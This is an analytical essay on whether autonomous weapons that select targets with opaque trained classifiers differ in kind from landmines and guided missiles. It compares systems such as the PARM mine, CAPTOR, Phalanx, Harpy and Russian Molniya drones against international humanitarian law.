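# Whether autonomous weapons whose reasoning cannot be retraced differ in kind from guided missiles and landmines

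## The claim, and the weapons it compares

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Warships have carried guns of this kind since the 1980s to shoot down incoming missiles, and drone makers have more recently begun adding software that recognises objects in camera images. Governments, soldiers and philosophers disagree about whether the newer weapons are a separate category or merely extend what landmines and guided missiles already do.

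One argument for a new category is that the decisions of these weapons cannot be explained. *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, a 2026 analysis in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, starts from the code of war that the jurist Francis Lieber wrote for Abraham Lincoln's government in 1863. On this reading, Lieber assumed that a person is behind every killing, and that others can identify, question and hold that person to account. According to the analysis, targeting software breaks with that assumption because, for the first time in the history of codified warfare, what determines who dies "can neither be summoned before a court nor articulate its reasoning". The software learns from examples. It turns sensor data into a score or a label by combining hundreds of millions of numerical parameters, and it leaves no chain of inference for a commander, lawyer or judge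 to read.

A landmine cannot explain itself to a court either, so that part of the claim is not new. But a landmine has no reasoning to explain. It explodes when a weight closes a switch, and any engineer can describe that mechanism. If anything is new, it must be that software now distinguishes between possible targets and that neither the software nor any person can afterwards explain its choices. The analysis also extends well beyond autonomous weapons. Its main case is Lavender, an Israeli system that drew up lists of targets in Gaza for officers to approve, which they reportedly did within seconds, so a person still gave the order. The point about opacity (people's inability to tell from a system's inner workings why it gave a particular output) applies to autonomous weapons only where they run the same type of software.

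In May 2025, an interviewer on the television programme *60 Minutes* told Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the American weapons maker Anduril Industries, that autonomous weapons frighten some people. Luckey replied that a weapon with no intelligence at all is a good deal scarier, according to CBS News' *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet*. He saw "no moral high ground" in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour, and said the real choice was between "smart weapons and dumb weapons". He also said that every Anduril weapon has a "kill switch" that lets a human operator intervene, as CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military* reports. Elsewhere he has called anti-ship mines "fundamentally autonomous", according to Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*.

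Luckey's reply combines two arguments. The first is that mines already kill without anyone choosing the victim, so that feature cannot be what makes the new weapons objectionable. The second is that a weapon that can tell a bus from a tank will kill fewer of the wrong people. Both have force, but neither addresses whether the weapon's decisions can be explained. A mine that could detect and spare a bus might still blow up a tractor one day for reasons nobody can find. The landmine is also a low standard to beat, since the harm mines did to civilians led states to write special treaties against them. Luckey has a financial interest in the comparison, because his company sells the alternative.

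### Three families of weapon

A landmine explodes when a person or vehicle comes near or touches it. Whoever lays it chooses the place and the type of trigger and then leaves, and the victim may come along years later. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, treats mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". Sexton and Carneal class them the same way in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101*, a primer from the American think tank Third Way, but official definitions disagree on whether mines count as autonomous weapons.

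A guided missile steers itself to a target or point that a person has usually chosen before launch. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016), gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot usually fires it at something beyond visual range, using only radar data, and the missile then finds its target with its own navigation and radar. Horowitz, who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, described a harder case in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot believes that a legitimate enemy radar lies ahead and launches a missile that homes on radars. The missile flies some distance unsupervised, then switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. That radar might be on the roof of a school. Horowitz observes that if this kind of homing counts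 as selecting a target, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

Autonomous weapons vary more than either of the older families. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines them as weapons whose sensor readings trigger a strike when they match a "target profile", the pattern of weight, heat, shape or radar signal that the weapon treats as a target. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles, fits the definition in automatic mode. So do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area, search it with sensors and dive on what they find. Israel's Harpy, for instance, searches for a certain type of radar.

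None of this requires artificial intelligence, as the ICRC stresses. The complaint about unexplained reasoning applies to weapons that carry a trained classifier, not to a Harpy following a simple rule. A trained classifier is software that labels what a sensor detects using numerical weights learned from examples, whereas older software used rules that a person wrote. A Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 may have carried one. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that human operators directed the drone to the station, and that investigators who examined the wreckage believe an onboard computer then picked out the specific object to hit, probably some propane tanks. The identification is open to dispute, as the United Nations and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons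 when they appealed for new rules that August, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

### What the law asks of an attacker

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, recur throughout this dispute. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires the attacker to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians where possible, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

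Suppose a commander wants to destroy a tank parked beside a school. The principle of distinction permits aiming at the tank. Whether the strike is proportionate depends on how many children are inside and how much losing the tank would affect the battle. The principle of precautions requires the commander to find out whether lessons are on, and perhaps to wait until evening.

Critics have long doubted that a machine could make such judgements. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that telling a fighter from a civilian means reading intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language, and that it was not credible to assume engineers would solve this. That was a prediction about what machines can do, and better software could prove it wrong. The ICRC instead argues that the rules bind people, so commanders and combatants must themselves judge whether an attack is lawful, whatever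 technical tasks they hand to a machine.

These rules mainly concern what the attacker knew, or could have found out, at the time. None of them expressly requires an explanation of how a machine selected its target. That explanation becomes important later, when an investigator or a court asks whether the attacker complied. Someone might therefore use an opaque weapon without breaking any of the three rules, so anyone who thinks opacity itself is the problem has to explain why.

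### The argument in four premises

Laid out step by step, the case for a new category runs as follows.

1. Autonomous weapons decide what to strike, while landmines and guided missiles do not.
2. When trained software does the deciding, people cannot retrace it.
3. People can always trace what a landmine or guided missile does to a human choice or a simple trigger.
4. A selection that nobody can retrace raises a problem distinct from inaccuracy or indiscriminateness.

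If all four are true, autonomous weapons that rely on trained software differ in kind from mines and guided missiles. "Selection" here means determining which particular person or object the weapon will strike, rather than which category of target it may strike. Retracing a selection means reconstructing it afterwards.

Campaigners for a ban assert the first half of premise 1 outright. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people* (2023) describes an algorithm making the decision to use force "instead of a human". The ICRC, introducing its 2025 paper, says more cautiously that the user does not choose the specific target and may not even know what it is. The same is true of someone who lays a mine. The ICRC also says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user, which describes a minefield equally well. So the best evidence that people have handed selection over to autonomous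 weapons is also evidence that they handed it over to mines long ago. The ICRC rejects the word "decision" for anything the weapon does, arguing that a human always decides to launch it and to carry out the attack. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, likewise treats every existing system as a tool in an operator's hands. A defender of the argument could give up the word "decide" and speak only of selection, but would still need to show that a mine does not select.

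The premise about retracing has scholarly support in a milder form. Bode and Huelss, in a book on how autonomous weapons affect norms on the use of force, expect that decisive parts of the process will "likely not be accessible to human reasoning". Responsible Statecraft's analysis goes further and calls the basis of a targeting decision unknowable by design. The difference matters because a better recorder would solve the problem if people cannot retrace a selection only because nobody saved the sensor data, but not if the learned weights themselves cannot be explained.

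The claim that people can always trace the older weapons' strikes to a human choice is probably the safest of the four for a pressure mine, but it is harder to defend for a radar-homing missile. Suppose the missile destroys a different radar from the one the pilot had in mind. Investigators can point to the pilot's choice to launch, but that choice does not explain why the missile struck this radar and not its neighbour. They could say the same of the Zaporizhzhia drone, which somebody also launched. Tracing a strike to a human choice must therefore mean more than finding who launched the weapon, or autonomous weapons would be as traceable as missiles. The two may differ in the step from launch to impact. An engineer can in principle state the missile's rule for picking a radar, but perhaps nobody can state the classifier's rule for picking a propane tank.

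The rest of the argument would be of limited interest without premise 4. Two drones might each strike a wrong target once in a thousand attacks. Engineers know that one fails when low sun blinds its camera, but nobody can say why the other fails. The drones are equally inaccurate, so if the second still seems worse, its opacity must be the reason. But the difference may still be one of accuracy, because a commander can avoid the known fault by attacking at noon.

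The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, which seems to support the premise. But it calls the whole class "unpredictable" weapons, so it is unclear whether it would object to a weapon that users can predict well and nobody can explain. A weapon can be predictable without being explainable, or the reverse, because predictability concerns what a user can foresee before launch and explanation concerns what anyone can reconstruct afterwards.

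### Three senses of "difference in kind"

Strictly, a difference in kind is one that is not a matter of degree and that creates a problem the older weapons do not pose at all. People in this debate use the phrase more loosely to mean a different mechanism, a different moral or legal problem, or the failure of safeguards that used to work.

Cars show how these can occur separately. An electric car and a petrol car have different mechanisms, but either one causes much the same injury when it hits a pedestrian at speed. At walking pace, the electric car is so quiet that blind pedestrians can no longer rely on hearing it, so regulators now require manufacturers to add a sound. A driverless car raises the question of who was driving, which the other two do not. A car doing 90 kilometres an hour outside a school differs only in degree from one doing 30, but that is no argument against the speed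 limit.

Of these, a different mechanism is the easiest to establish for weapons, and the least informative. E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) contrasts the Phalanx and the Patriot missile-defence system, which operate within parameters they cannot change, with future weapons that might learn in the field and adjust their own code. The contrast is real, but a classifier whose weights engineers freeze before launch does not rewrite itself either. In Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* (2026), the philosopher Ryan Jenkins draws a different contrast, saying that the newest weapons take people out of the "kill chain" altogether, while earlier automation took over single functions such as detection or tracking. Once a minefield is laid, nobody is in the chain, so this too separates the new weapons more clearly from missiles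 than from mines.

The moral or legal sense is the one that the four premises need, and it comes closest to the strict definition.

A separate objection concerns failing safeguards. According to the ICRC, militaries have kept most autonomous weapons tolerable by aiming them at objects such as missiles and radars, keeping civilians away, fixing many of them in place and having an operator watch in real time. Mobile weapons that attack a wider range of targets make these safeguards harder to maintain. UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC president Spoljaric used the language of degree in their August 2026 appeal, warning of a world where accountability is "increasingly elusive" because responsibility becomes harder to establish.

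Defenders answer that existing safeguards can be extended to autonomous weapons. An opinion column, The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*, denies that autonomous killing is a novel moral category and points to the standing orders by which commanders already loosen or tighten permission to fire. Under such orders, an autonomous weapon might attack warships freely in an emptied strait but need a human's approval for each strike in a crowded city. The proposal addresses where and when to trust the weapon, but it would not help an investigator learn why the weapon struck a particular ship.

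Even if the sceptics are right that the new weapons differ only in degree, the degree may matter a great deal. Horowitz sees little ethical difference between a simple autonomous munition and a guided one, because a person still chooses to launch it on what is presumably sufficient information. The Harpy will destroy a radar on a school roof, but it does not follow a complicated algorithm that would make it inherently unpredictable. He worries more about munitions that could loiter for days and travel the world in search of particular people, and about drones that patrol for insurgents, because those machines do more to distinguish targets from bystanders. Although no single step along that scale has to mark the start of a new kind of weapon, a commander could reasonably launch a Harpy at an air-defence site and refuse to send the patrolling drone over a town.

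## How each weapon settles what it hits

Before a weapon strikes, somebody or something has to settle the category of target, the individual target, the place and the time. A bomber crew may know all of these before take-off, while a soldier who lays a mine settles only the place, and the rest depends on the trigger and who passes by. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) points out that military doctrine treats selection as a series of steps rather than a single choice. In NATO, political leaders define which sets of targets the staffs may consider, officers narrow the pool through intelligence, legal and practical checks, and whoever carries out the attack must positively identify the target just before firing. Autonomous weapons take over only the end of this process, finding a member of a category that an operator has specified. The weapons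 below differ in how far people narrow the pool before laying or launching them.

### Nine weapons, from the pressure mine to the trained drone

The designer of a pressure mine determines the category of target by setting the weight that triggers it, the soldier who lays the mine chooses the place, and whoever treads on it determines the individual target and the moment. Even this trigger distinguishes between targets, since a person can walk safely across an anti-tank mine that needs the weight of a vehicle. Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, nonetheless denies that a tripwire mine selects anything, because it is only ever off or on, but accepts that some anti-tank mines select crudely. Sauer's example is the German PARM, which stands beside a vehicle's path and fires an armour-piercing warhead into its flank. The mine fires when pressure on a fibre-optic cable laid across the path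 changes the amount of light inside the cable. A tank sets it off, but a car can cross safely. However, the cable is also a simple trigger with a threshold. The PARM differs from the tripwire mine because few things other than tanks exceed its threshold, whereas anybody can set off a tripwire by walking into it.

An influence mine reacts to a vehicle's sound, magnetism or vibration, so it needs no contact. The American CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that entered service in 1979, was anchored to the ocean floor and used a sonar that ignored surface ships and detected submarines. When it detected a hostile submarine, it would release a torpedo to hunt the submarine down. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from an American think tank, rates the risk of hitting the wrong thing as extremely low, since there was nothing civilian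 at that depth and friendly crews knew where the mines were. Engineers fixed the category of target as an acoustic pattern, and the place grew from a point to the whole area the torpedo could reach.

People make every targeting decision for a bomb guided to fixed coordinates. A planner picks a building where soldiers are staying and enters its position, and the bomb steers there using satellite signals. It has no sensor to detect what is there, so it will still hit the building if the soldiers have moved out and a family has moved in.

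Some missiles home in on a radar that the crew has identified, so they follow a chosen object instead of a chosen point. The crew detects the radar's transmissions, judges its type and whose it is, and launches once the missile's seeker is tracking the signal. Because a person has already picked the target, the ICRC does not count "locking on" to a predefined target as the kind of autonomy that makes a weapon autonomous.

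Other missiles, like the one in Horowitz's example of a radar on a school roof, lock on only after launch, because the target is out of the seeker's range when the crew fires. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes these missiles as semi-autonomous only if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view when it activates. The missile itself does not guarantee that it will attack the target the crew chose, because that depends on what else is nearby at that moment.

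With a sensor-fused munition, the crew chooses a group of vehicles and the weapon selects individual targets within it. The American CBU-105 glides over the group and scatters 40 small charges, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle. According to CNAS, one bomb can cover an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and American forces used it in Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon considers the weapon semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, but the ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions among autonomous weapons because no person chose the specific vehicle.

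The Phalanx ship defence gun entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, without operator input. Engineers set the category of target in advance, the ship's position determines where the gun fires, and the arrival of an enemy missile determines when. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) explain that such guns have troubled critics so little because they are fixed in place, are supervised and have a simple target profile (projectiles in the sky).

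Israel's Harpy searches for enemy radars on its own. Its operators set the types of radar it listens for, the search area and how long it searches, but they need not know whether any radar is there. The timing of the attack depends on when an enemy crew switches one on. A later model, the Mini Harpy, adds a camera so that a person can watch and approve the attack. Kayser and Pletsch note that its maker also advertises a "fully autonomous" mode, and that it is unclear what this mode involves.

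The last weapon is a drone with a trained image classifier. In July 2026 Ukrainian forces recovered a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, that carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. It follows preset waypoints, then uses its onboard network to search for, identify and attack a target, according to *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that developers typically train such software on thousands of images to recognise broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". The operators choose the area and the classes of object, and the software selects the specific target.

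| Weapon | Who or what fixes the category | ...the individual target | ...the place | ...the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Designer, by setting a trigger weight | Whoever or whatever presses the trigger | Person who lays it | The victim's arrival, perhaps years later |
| Influence mine | Designer, by writing a signature | The mine's sensor, from whatever passes | Person who lays it, to within the weapon's reach | The vehicle's arrival |
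| Bomb guided to coordinates | Planner | Planner | Planner | Crew |
| Missile homing on an identified radar | Crew | Crew | Crew, by locating the radar | Crew |
| Missile that locks on after launch | Crew | Crew in intention, the seeker in fact | Crew, to within the seeker's view | Crew, to within the flight time |
| Sensor-fused munition | Designer, by writing a signature | Each small charge, within a formation the crew chose | Crew, to within the area covered | Crew |
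| Phalanx in automatic mode | Engineers, by writing a profile | The gun's radar and computer | The ship's position and the gun's range | The incoming missile's arrival |
| Harpy | Whoever loads the radar signals | The seeker | Operators, to within a search area | The enemy crew, by switching on a radar |
| Drone with trained classifier | Operators name the classes; training sets their limits | The classifier | Operators, to within a search area | The classifier, to within the flight time |

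Weapons differ by degree in where and when they can strike. Someone who lays a mine knows exactly where it will explode but not when, while the operators of a Harpy, a loitering weapon, know roughly which district it will strike and on which afternoon. A mine covers a tiny area for years, and a homing missile covers a large one for minutes. A loitering weapon can search a large area for hours, which neither of the others can do, but this is still a difference in the amount of area and time.

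In the mine, the oldest of these weapons, the trigger and the victim determine the individual target. People choose it for the guided bomb, and sensors determine it again in the sensor-fused munition and the Phalanx, so there is no steady progression from old weapons to new. The premise that autonomous weapons pick their targets while mines and missiles do not is therefore too broad, whether or not picking counts as a decision. It holds for the bomb and for a missile fired at an identified radar, but not for the CAPTOR mine, which responded to submarines and not to ships decades before anyone put a neural network in a drone.

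The category column shows that a person defined what counts as a target for each of the first eight weapons by specifying a weight, a position, a sound or a signal. The drone introduces a new method, in which a person supplies a name for the target category and many examples.

### A missile with a wider and wider search area

Suppose a crew fires an anti-ship missile at a frigate beyond the horizon. The frigate can make 30 knots and the missile needs half an hour to arrive. By then the frigate could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. If the flight takes an hour, the circle is four times as large. Suppose also that these waters hold, on average, one other ship per 7,000 square nautical miles that the seeker would mistake for the frigate. If those ships are spread at random, the chance that at least one is inside the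 circle is about one in ten for a half-hour flight and one in three for an hour-long flight by the same missile.

The American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile entered service in the early 1980s. According to CNAS, if it reached the end of its flight without finding a ship, it used radar to search the area the target could have reached at top speed since launch. The crew intended to hit a particular ship, but the search could lead the missile to another. The US Navy never fired it in combat and has since retired it.

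After the 1991 Gulf War, the Americans developed LOCAAS, a small cruise missile meant to find targets whose positions were unknown at launch. During the war, Iraqi crews had hidden their ballistic missile launchers, fired and driven off, so nobody could give a weapon the position of any particular launcher. LOCAAS was to fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything whose signature matched one in its library. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of striking the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer. A data link to an operator would have dealt with this problem but made the missile more expensive and introduced new weaknesses.

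The Department of Defense distinguishes these cases by what the operator selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", and a weapon that attacks only that formation is semi-autonomous. A model of tank is not such a group. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when the crew sends it after a company of tanks that a scout has just reported, and autonomous when the crew sends it to look for any tank of that model in the same valley.

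Gubrud (2015), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks this distinction will not last. Gubrud's example is the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, then about to enter production. Its maker's promotional video showed it searching for an enemy fleet, picking out its target from several ships, and planning its approach, all without human contact. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud objects that the American definition leaves open whether an operator must specify a target by name, type, place or behaviour, so officials can stretch it as the technology improves. Gubrud would call any weapon autonomous if it can complete an attack without further human intervention. That test is easy to apply, but, as Horowitz has pointed out, it also covers homing weapons that armed forces have used since the Second World War. Gubrud accepts this and proposes that a treaty list the older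 weapons it exempts.

The American definition captures a difference that counting the ships in a circle misses. If the crew meant to sink one frigate and the missile sinks its sister ship, the missile has hit the wrong target, even though both were lawful. If the crew sent it to sink any frigate of that class, there was no wrong frigate to hit. An investigator asking why the missile hit a particular ship can, in the first case, compare the result with what the crew intended. In the second, the crew had no preference among the frigates, so only the missile's path, sensors and matching rule can explain why it hit that one. The two cases differ in the crew's plan, whereas the hardware and the odds of a mix-up change only gradually. The difference also has nothing to do with artificial intelligence, since LOCAAS matched its targets against a library that people had approved.

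### From a written target profile to a learned one

A written target profile is a rule that someone could print out and read. A pressure mine's profile might be a single condition, such as exploding if the load exceeds 150 kilograms. A radar-seeking weapon's profile might be a list of signals, each with a range of frequencies and a range of pulse intervals. CNAS describes the target libraries in American autonomous weapons in these terms. The software compares a possible target's characteristics with the entries, and the weapon attacks only if one matches.

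Written profiles still involve guesswork. Gubrud explains that an anti-ship missile receives radar and infrared signals that vary with the viewing angle, the weather and the enemy's countermeasures. Its computers score how well these signals match the database, and the missile attacks if the score passes a threshold. Engineers can set that threshold high, but if they demanded certainty, the missile would never hit anything. So weapons were using scores and thresholds, and occasionally making false matches, well before they carried classifiers.

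To build a learned profile, developers collect pictures, label what each one shows, and run a program that adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the software's answers mostly agree with the labels. In the field, the software calculates a score *f(x, w)* for each new picture *x*, where *w* stands for the weights. If the score for "tank" exceeds a threshold, the software treats the object as a tank. Developers choose the examples, the labels, the general form of *f* and the threshold, but they do not write the matching rule, because the training process produces the weights that determine which objects fall inside the category.

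The module in the drone that killed three people at Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so investigators could read the code that named the classes of object it was to attack, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports. A person had chosen those classes, which included propane tanks, but nobody had written a rule for deciding whether a white water tank on a farm counts as a propane tank. The city's defenders have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around real propane tanks to throw off the recognition software. People who want to hide a tank from a classifier have to experiment, whereas a radar crew that fears a Harpy knows it can switch off the radar, because the weapon detects the radar's signal.

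One objection is that the change from written to learned is also a matter of degree. Kayser and Pletsch quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares software to a thermostat and says that two rules are plainly not artificial intelligence, but that it is hard to say whether 17 or 20 would be. A signal library with ten thousand entries would be tedious to read, but an engineer could still look up which entry had matched, and a person would have approved each one. Learned systems that are easy to read are more troublesome cases. A developer might use training data to fit a single number, such as the best trigger weight for a mine, and the result would be both learned and readable. Kayser and Pletsch also cite research that proposes interpretable models as an accurate alternative to opaque ones. A learned system is therefore not always opaque, though a large image classifier usually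 is.

Camera guidance is also decades old. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian survey from November 2026 by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating in the 1980s by comparing the view below with stored images of the terrain. Somebody had to supply the image of each place in advance, whereas a classifier can label a vehicle that no one on the attacking side has ever seen.

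### A mine that recognises tanks

The LOCAAS missile had a great deal of freedom to search for targets that matched a written profile. A mine with a classifier cannot move but uses a learned profile, so it is a good test of whether the learning matters by itself.

Sauer imagines a successor to the PARM mine with the Russian T-72 tank as one of its targets. It keeps the fibre-optic cable and adds a thermal camera, an acoustic sensor and a trained model that checks whether the approaching object has tracks, a turret and the right outline. The mine fires only if the object is as heavy as a battle tank and its appearance, heat, exhaust and sound match those of a T-72. Soldiers can switch it on and off remotely over an encrypted network. The old PARM deactivates itself after a set period but has no remote control. The old PARM could destroy a heavy civilian lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre,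 because the pebble would concentrate the lorry's weight on one point of the cable.

Sauer concludes that the new mine would be legally and ethically better, and the way its trigger works supports this. The cable and the classifier must both respond before the mine fires, so if soldiers lay it where they would have laid the old one, it destroys only things the old one would also have destroyed. Suppose a hundred lorries with pebbles in their tyres drive past. The old PARM would have blown up all of them, whereas the new mine lets ninety-nine through and blows up the last, perhaps for reasons nobody can discover.

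That guarantee depends on the wiring. If the manufacturer drops the cable to save money and relies on the camera, the classifier can select victims that the old mine would have ignored. Sauer raises this possibility and asks whether designers should keep the cable so that an enemy could not trick the mine into firing at a minivan. So it matters whether a classifier can only block an attack that a simpler trigger would have started, or can start one by itself. In the drones over Zaporizhzhia, as investigators describe them, the classifier selects the target.

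The guarantee also assumes that soldiers would not change their habits. An army that trusts its mines not to explode under cars might lay them across roads it would once have left clear. Sauer asks whether a false alarm rate of one in a million would be safe enough, or whether it should be one in ten million. If that is the rate per passing vehicle, and a thousand civilian vehicles use a road each day, the first rate means a mistaken explosion about every three years and the second about every 27 years. Either rate is tolerable if soldiers remove the mines after a month, but not if they forget the mines and the risk builds up over years.

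The mine did not exist in this form when Sauer wrote in October 2024, though some mines then coming onto the market worked in much the same way. It is an awkward case for the argument that an unexplainable selection is enough to make a weapon new in kind. Under that argument, this mine belongs in the new category with a drone that roams a city, while the PARM that kills more lorry drivers stays in the old one. A supporter could avoid this by limiting the claim to weapons whose classifiers can start an attack unprompted, but opacity would then no longer be the only criterion.

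### Software that keeps learning

In all the weapons discussed so far, the target profile is fixed before launch. A classifier with fixed weights gives the same picture the same score on the test range and over the battlefield, even if nobody can explain the score. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* calls such systems static and contrasts them with continual learning, in which the software keeps updating itself with new data after deployment. A weapon that learned this way would strike with different weights from the ones testers certified, because its weights would depend on everything it had recorded since leaving the factory. An enemy could also corrupt what it learned, for instance by driving decoys past its sensors until the software began to misidentify targets.

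Continual learning goes further than a learned profile because it makes a weapon's test record less reliable. A commander who cannot understand a static classifier can still rely on its test record, at least in conditions like those of the tests, but if the classifier keeps learning, the record describes an earlier version of the software. The Department of Defense requires testers to check that changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests have not degraded its critical safety features. It also requires a new senior review if new algorithms take the weapon substantially outside what officials approved. Those rules suit software that people update from time to time, but it is hard to see how anyone could apply them to weights that change in flight.

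There is no good evidence that any weapon in use keeps learning after it is deployed. Homeland Security News Wire states that the strikes reported in Ukraine in 2026 did not involve software adapting to battlefield data. To improve, a classifier usually needs feedback on whether its last answer was right, and a drone that explodes on its target gets none. Continual learning would be more likely to appear in a reusable patrol drone, or in a swarm whose members share what they record.

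Armies already have a slower version of it, with people in the loop between flights. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from another American think tank, describes small onboard models that developers can quickly retrain and update as conditions change. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, believes Russia uses its V2U loitering munition to train its neural network. Each drone's weights are still fixed at takeoff, but a drone launched in June may carry different weights from one launched in May. Testers can in principle check each version, though it is unclear whether anyone does so during a war.

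Trained classifiers are past the proposal stage. Tom's Hardware dates the V2U's first combat use to February 2025 and reports that Russia is thought to have begun AI-guided test flights of the Molniya in May 2026. It also cites Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. In July 2026 Beskrestnov described autonomous target selection as being in the early stages of combat testing on both sides. A year earlier, according to TechSpot, a Ukrainian general claimed that another Russian drone, the MS001, needs no coordinates and picks the highest-priority targets by itself.

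Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to stress the threat, and the hardware alone is weak evidence. Ukrainian forces captured a Russian Lancet drone with a powerful Nvidia processor in early 2023, but the AI scientist Alexander Nedergaard told Kayser and Pletsch that such a chip would suit navigation as well as it suited image recognition. The list of target classes in the Zaporizhzhia module is much stronger evidence. Even so, whether a drone belongs in the last row of the table may depend on a setting. Kayser and Pletsch found that most loitering munitions appeared to have an operator who approves the attack, and that a manufacturer could easily remove that step.

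## Whether a weapon can be said to decide

Campaigners use the word "decision" for what the classifier in the Zaporizhzhia drone appears to have done. Stop Killer Robots' web page *Military and killer robots* warns that the world is getting closer to "machines making decisions over who to kill". The first premise of the case for a new category is that autonomous weapons decide what to strike, while landmines and guided missiles do not. But people use "decide" for several things, and a mine does some of them.

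### Four meanings of "decide"

In the weakest sense, a device decides when it reacts to a trigger, as a smoke alarm does when smoke reaches its sensor. In a stronger sense, it decides when it sorts things by a criterion, as a vending machine does when it accepts coins and returns buttons. Choosing between alternatives requires at least two options that both qualify and some way of preferring one, as when a satnav compares two open roads and picks the quicker. The most demanding sense is acting for a reason. A judge who frees a prisoner because the evidence was weak understands the evidence, treats that weakness as a reason for release, and can answer someone who disagrees.

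| Weapon | Reacts to a trigger | Sorts by a criterion | Chooses between alternatives | Acts for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Yes, to a weight | Barely: heavy enough or not | No | No |
| Missile homing on an identified radar | Yes, to the radar's signal | Yes, it follows the signal the crew picked out | Not if only that radar is in view | No |
| Harpy | Yes, to a radar signal | Yes, against a stored library | Only if several radars match and its software ranks them | No |
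| Drone with trained classifier | Yes, to a camera image | Yes, by a learned score | Only if several objects qualify and its software ranks them | No |

All four weapons react to a trigger and none acts for a reason, so neither sense of "decide" separates the new weapons from the old. The premise depends on a third sense, stronger than reacting to a trigger but weaker than acting for a reason.

Sorting targets does not clearly separate autonomous weapons from older ones. Dumouchel (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, contrasts a landmine, which always responds to its trigger in the same way, with a more complex machine that can adjust its response as circumstances change. The Harpy adjusts by breaking off its dive if the radar stops transmitting before impact. But Dumouchel sees no clear border between automatic and autonomous machines, and the older weapons support this view.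 The PARM mine lets cars pass and the CAPTOR mine ignored surface ships, so both sorted what came near them.

Choosing between alternatives divides weapons more sharply, but it doesn't separate autonomous weapons from guided missiles. Suppose engineers want a drone to favour air-defence launchers over howitzers, so they give launchers a weight of 3 and howitzers a weight of 2. In flight, the classifier scores one vehicle at 0.82 as a launcher and another at 0.95 as a howitzer, both above the threshold of 0.8. Multiplying each score by its weight gives 2.46 for the launcher and 1.90 for the howitzer, so the drone attacks the launcher. A simpler drone might attack the first vehicle that passes the threshold. It would not be choosing between alternatives, yet it would worry critics just as much. Some anti-ship missiles, meanwhile, can pick one ship out of several.

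The example also shows that choosing and opacity are separate. People set the weights, and anyone can check the multiplication. The 0.82 may be impossible to explain, but the classifier produced it while sorting, before the choice.

### Selection as a process that people and machine share

Sari analyses selection rather than decision. In ordinary English, to select something is to pick it in preference to something else. Selection therefore requires a pool of candidates, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision to prefer some over the rest.

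NATO staffs go through these steps repeatedly. If analysts find a warehouse that may hold ammunition, somebody proposes it for a list of candidate targets, intelligence staff test how reliable and recent the evidence is, and a further review establishes whether the warehouse is a lawful target. Even then, it may go on a list of restricted targets or wait while the commander ranks it against bridges and radar sites. When a target appears too late for this process, such as a rocket launcher driving out of a barn, one small team may run the same checks in quick succession.

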